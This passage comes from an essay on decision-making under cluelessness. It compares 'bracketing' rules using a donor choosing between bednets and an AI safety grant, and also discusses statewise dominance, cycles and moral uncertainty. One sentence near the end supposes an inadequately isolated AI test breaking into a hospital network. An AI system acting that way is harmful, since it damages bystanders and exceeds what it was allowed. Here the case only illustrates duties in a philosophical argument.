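The grant would barely affect the 200 children, so if the donor counts only them, the nets are better on every function. If she adds everyone else now alive, the functions disagree about which option is better. Adding future people makes the disagreement much larger, because the same change in risk would affect billions of expected lives in a long future. She therefore brackets out everyone but the children, and top-down bracketing recommends the nets.

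Treating everyone else as one block slightly simplifies the definition. If each person is a separate location, the grant changes each one's chance of survival by up to 3 in ten million, and the donor could add about 667 million people to the set containing the children before the grant became better under the optimistic function. The maximal sets are then larger, but the nets are still better on all of them.

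Now suppose the donor finds a project that helps people alive today on all three functions, by 2,400, 1,600 or 800 expected lives.

| People counted | Optimistic | Middle | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 200 children | −200 | −200 | −200 |
| Everyone else now alive | +2,400 | +1,600 | +800 |
| Everyone now alive | +2,200 | +1,400 | +600 |

The nets are still better for the children alone, but the children no longer form a maximal set, because she can add everyone else now alive without becoming clueless. The grant is better for this larger set on every function, so she should now choose the grant under bracketing. She may still be clueless about later generations, because a technique that keeps AI systems obedient might protect people alive today but also help a dictator's regime last for centuries. Under bracketing, she sets those later effects aside in both cases, so her choice depends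 on what she can establish about people now living.

The size of the grant's benefit to them also matters. Suppose the lowest estimate were +150 instead of +800. The grant would still be good for everyone else now alive on all three functions, but with the children included the totals would be +2,200, +1,400 and −50. One maximal set would then favour the nets and another would favour the grant, so bracketing would rank neither act above the other.

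The figure of 2,400 is also fairly optimistic. It is based on a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe and the assumption that $1 billion of good work prevents 1 per cent of such catastrophes. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, as in Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate, a million dollars saves 80 living people in expectation. The nets would then save 120 more lives than the grant, even if we were sure that the grant lowers the risk.

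Kollin and colleagues argue that bracketing favours work on near-term problems over work aimed at the far future. A reader of Clifton's summary objected that AI might kill the recipients of bednets quite soon, so a donor who cares only about people alive today could still prefer AI safety. The tables show that such a preference is possible. DiGiovanni replied that he doubts that any known project lowers the risk from AI in expectation, and that even one that did might do less for present beings than the best animal welfare charities. The disagreement is therefore partly about questions that people could gather evidence on within their lifetimes, such as whether a safety technique prevents failures in systems now in use.

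#### Choosing the locations

The examples assume that the donor can separate people now alive from people who will live later. But nearly any choice changes who will exist. If the locations are persons, she can build one maximal set around happy people who will exist only if she buys the nets, and another around happy people who will exist only if she funds the grant. The two sets support opposite choices, so bracketing does not determine which she should make.

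Bracketing regions of space and time avoids this problem. A patch of the earth in 2300 may contain a happy person whichever act she chooses, though a different one in each case. If she can't tell which act makes that patch better, she brackets it out. But it seems odd to build a moral theory on regions, since what matters is what happens to the people or animals in them. Clifton says this worries him and he doesn't know the right answer, though he is open to the idea that regions are the best anyone can do.

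Maximal sets can also conflict over near-term effects. A campaign that persuades people to eat less meat would spare farmed animals from suffering, but it might also leave more land for wild animals, whose lives may contain more suffering than happiness. A maximal set that starts with the farmed animals can count in favour of the campaign, and one that starts with the wild animals can count against it. Even a donor who ignores the far future would then have no verdict on the campaign.

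#### Top-down or bottom-up

Kollin and colleagues also consider a bottom-up version, in which the donor ignores each beneficiary about whom she is clueless and adds up the effects on the rest. They reject it because it violates statewise dominance, the principle that an act is better if its total is higher however things turn out. An invented case with three people shows the violation. Each number is the advantage of act A over act B for one person in one of two possible states of the world. The donor doesn't know which state is actual or how likely either is.

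| State | Ann | Bob | Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry year | +5 | −3 | −1 | +1 |
| Wet year | −3 | +5 | −1 | +1 |

The donor is clueless about whether A or B is better for Ann, and likewise for Bob, so bottom-up bracketing sets them both aside. Only Cara remains, and she is better off under B, so the bottom-up version recommends B. But A does more good in total whatever the weather, so the donor isn't clueless about the three people together, and top-down bracketing recommends A.

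According to *Results*, Impartial Partially's prize-winning essay for the critiques competition defended the bottom-up version by arguing that altruistic reasons come from individual people. On this view, Cara has a complaint against A, and the donor can't tell whether Ann or Bob has one against either act, so the donor has no reason to override Cara for the sake of a total. This persuaded DiGiovanni to take the bottom-up version more seriously. Mogensen replied that the verdict may depend on how one identifies people across outcomes. "Whoever will be worst off under B" may not be the same person as someone identified by name, and an act can be worse for one but not the other.

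The essay has a fair point about what matters, but a rule that can choose less total good in every possible state is hard to accept, at least for someone who wants to do as much good as possible. DiGiovanni also doubts that either version will give much advice if it uses the locations that matter morally. Saving a child with a bednet will probably be good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and nobody knows how to weigh the benefits against the harms.

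#### Cycles and later choices

Both versions can rank acts in a circle. Kollin and colleagues give an example with three acts and two locations, and the same example can be reproduced with two probability functions.

| Comparison | Location 1, both functions | Location 2, function p | Location 2, function q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | +1 | −18 | +8 |
| B minus C | +1 | +10 | −18 |
| C minus A | −2 | +8 | +10 |

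When the donor compares A with B, the functions rank them differently at location 2 and in total, so she goes by location 1 and prefers A. She prefers B to C for the same reason. But C is better than A in total by 6 on p and by 8 on q, so she prefers C to A.

Clifton and his co-authors reply that a person with circular rankings can still choose. They suggest the uncovered choice rule, which permits any act that no other act covers. One act covers another if it ranks above that act and everything that ranks above the first also ranks above the second. In this example nothing covers A, B or C, so the donor may choose any of them. The circle doesn't prevent her from choosing, but the rule gives her no guidance about which act to pick.

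Circular preferences also seem to expose her to a money pump, since she might pay to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B. The proposed solution is to compare whole plans instead of single swaps. She first limits herself to plans she could carry out while acting on total consequences, which rules out those that lose money for nothing, and then applies bracketing.

This prevents the loss, but their version fixes the bracket-set at the start and never revises it. A donor who buys nets this year may learn next year that an AI project helps people now alive on every function, and she would want to act on that. The theory also does not yet cover how much she should spend to make such a discovery, and Clifton acknowledges that it needs more work here. The gap matters for AI because evidence about present systems changes quickly, and a single result could move a donor from the first table to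 the second.

### Reasons that do not depend on total consequences

Even if the donor cannot choose by comparing total consequences, she can still be guided by honesty, compassion and loyalty to friends, as DiGiovanni stresses. Clifton is reluctant to let Thornley's rule override other moral views he finds plausible, because being best on a single probability function is weak support for an option.

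A donor who is unsure which moral theory is true faces a further difficulty, because a theory without a verdict can spread its indecision to the others. Suppose she is tempted to exaggerate a project's results to raise money for it. She gives a credence of 0.9 to impartial consequentialism, which values the lie at anything from −1,000 to +1,000, and 0.1 to common-sense morality, which values it at −50. If she averages the two, the result runs from

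0.9 × (−1,000) + 0.1 × (−50) = −905 to 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × (−50) = +895,

so she can't even conclude that she shouldn't lie.

In *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025), DiGiovanni applies bracketing to moral theories instead of people. The donor sets aside the views on which her options can't be compared and acts on the rest, which here means telling the truth. This is plausible for the lie, but the result may depend on how she divides up the views. Suppose she also gives some credence to a version of consequentialism that uses exact credences. Her options can be compared on that view, and it may imply that millions of lives depend on her choice. If she keeps that view when she sets aside the others, her uncertain best guess could again determine what she does.

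Duties can guide a person only if they concern what she does fairly directly. If she counted every remote death as a harm she had done, she would face the paralysis that MacAskill and Mogensen described. A company that lets a badly isolated AI test break into a hospital's network has wronged the hospital, whatever the attack does to the long-run future, so it has a reason to isolate its tests that doesn't depend on any forecast about extinction.

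Such duties usually restrict how people pursue AI safety but don't settle how much of it a donor should fund. She shouldn't mislead other donors about the evidence, or pay for research that puts bystanders at serious risk without their consent. If she has already promised the money, she should keep the promise. If she hasn't, and she wants to help people alive today, compassion gives her a reason to buy bednets. It gives her a similar reason to fund AI safety only if she has grounds to believe the particular project will protect them.
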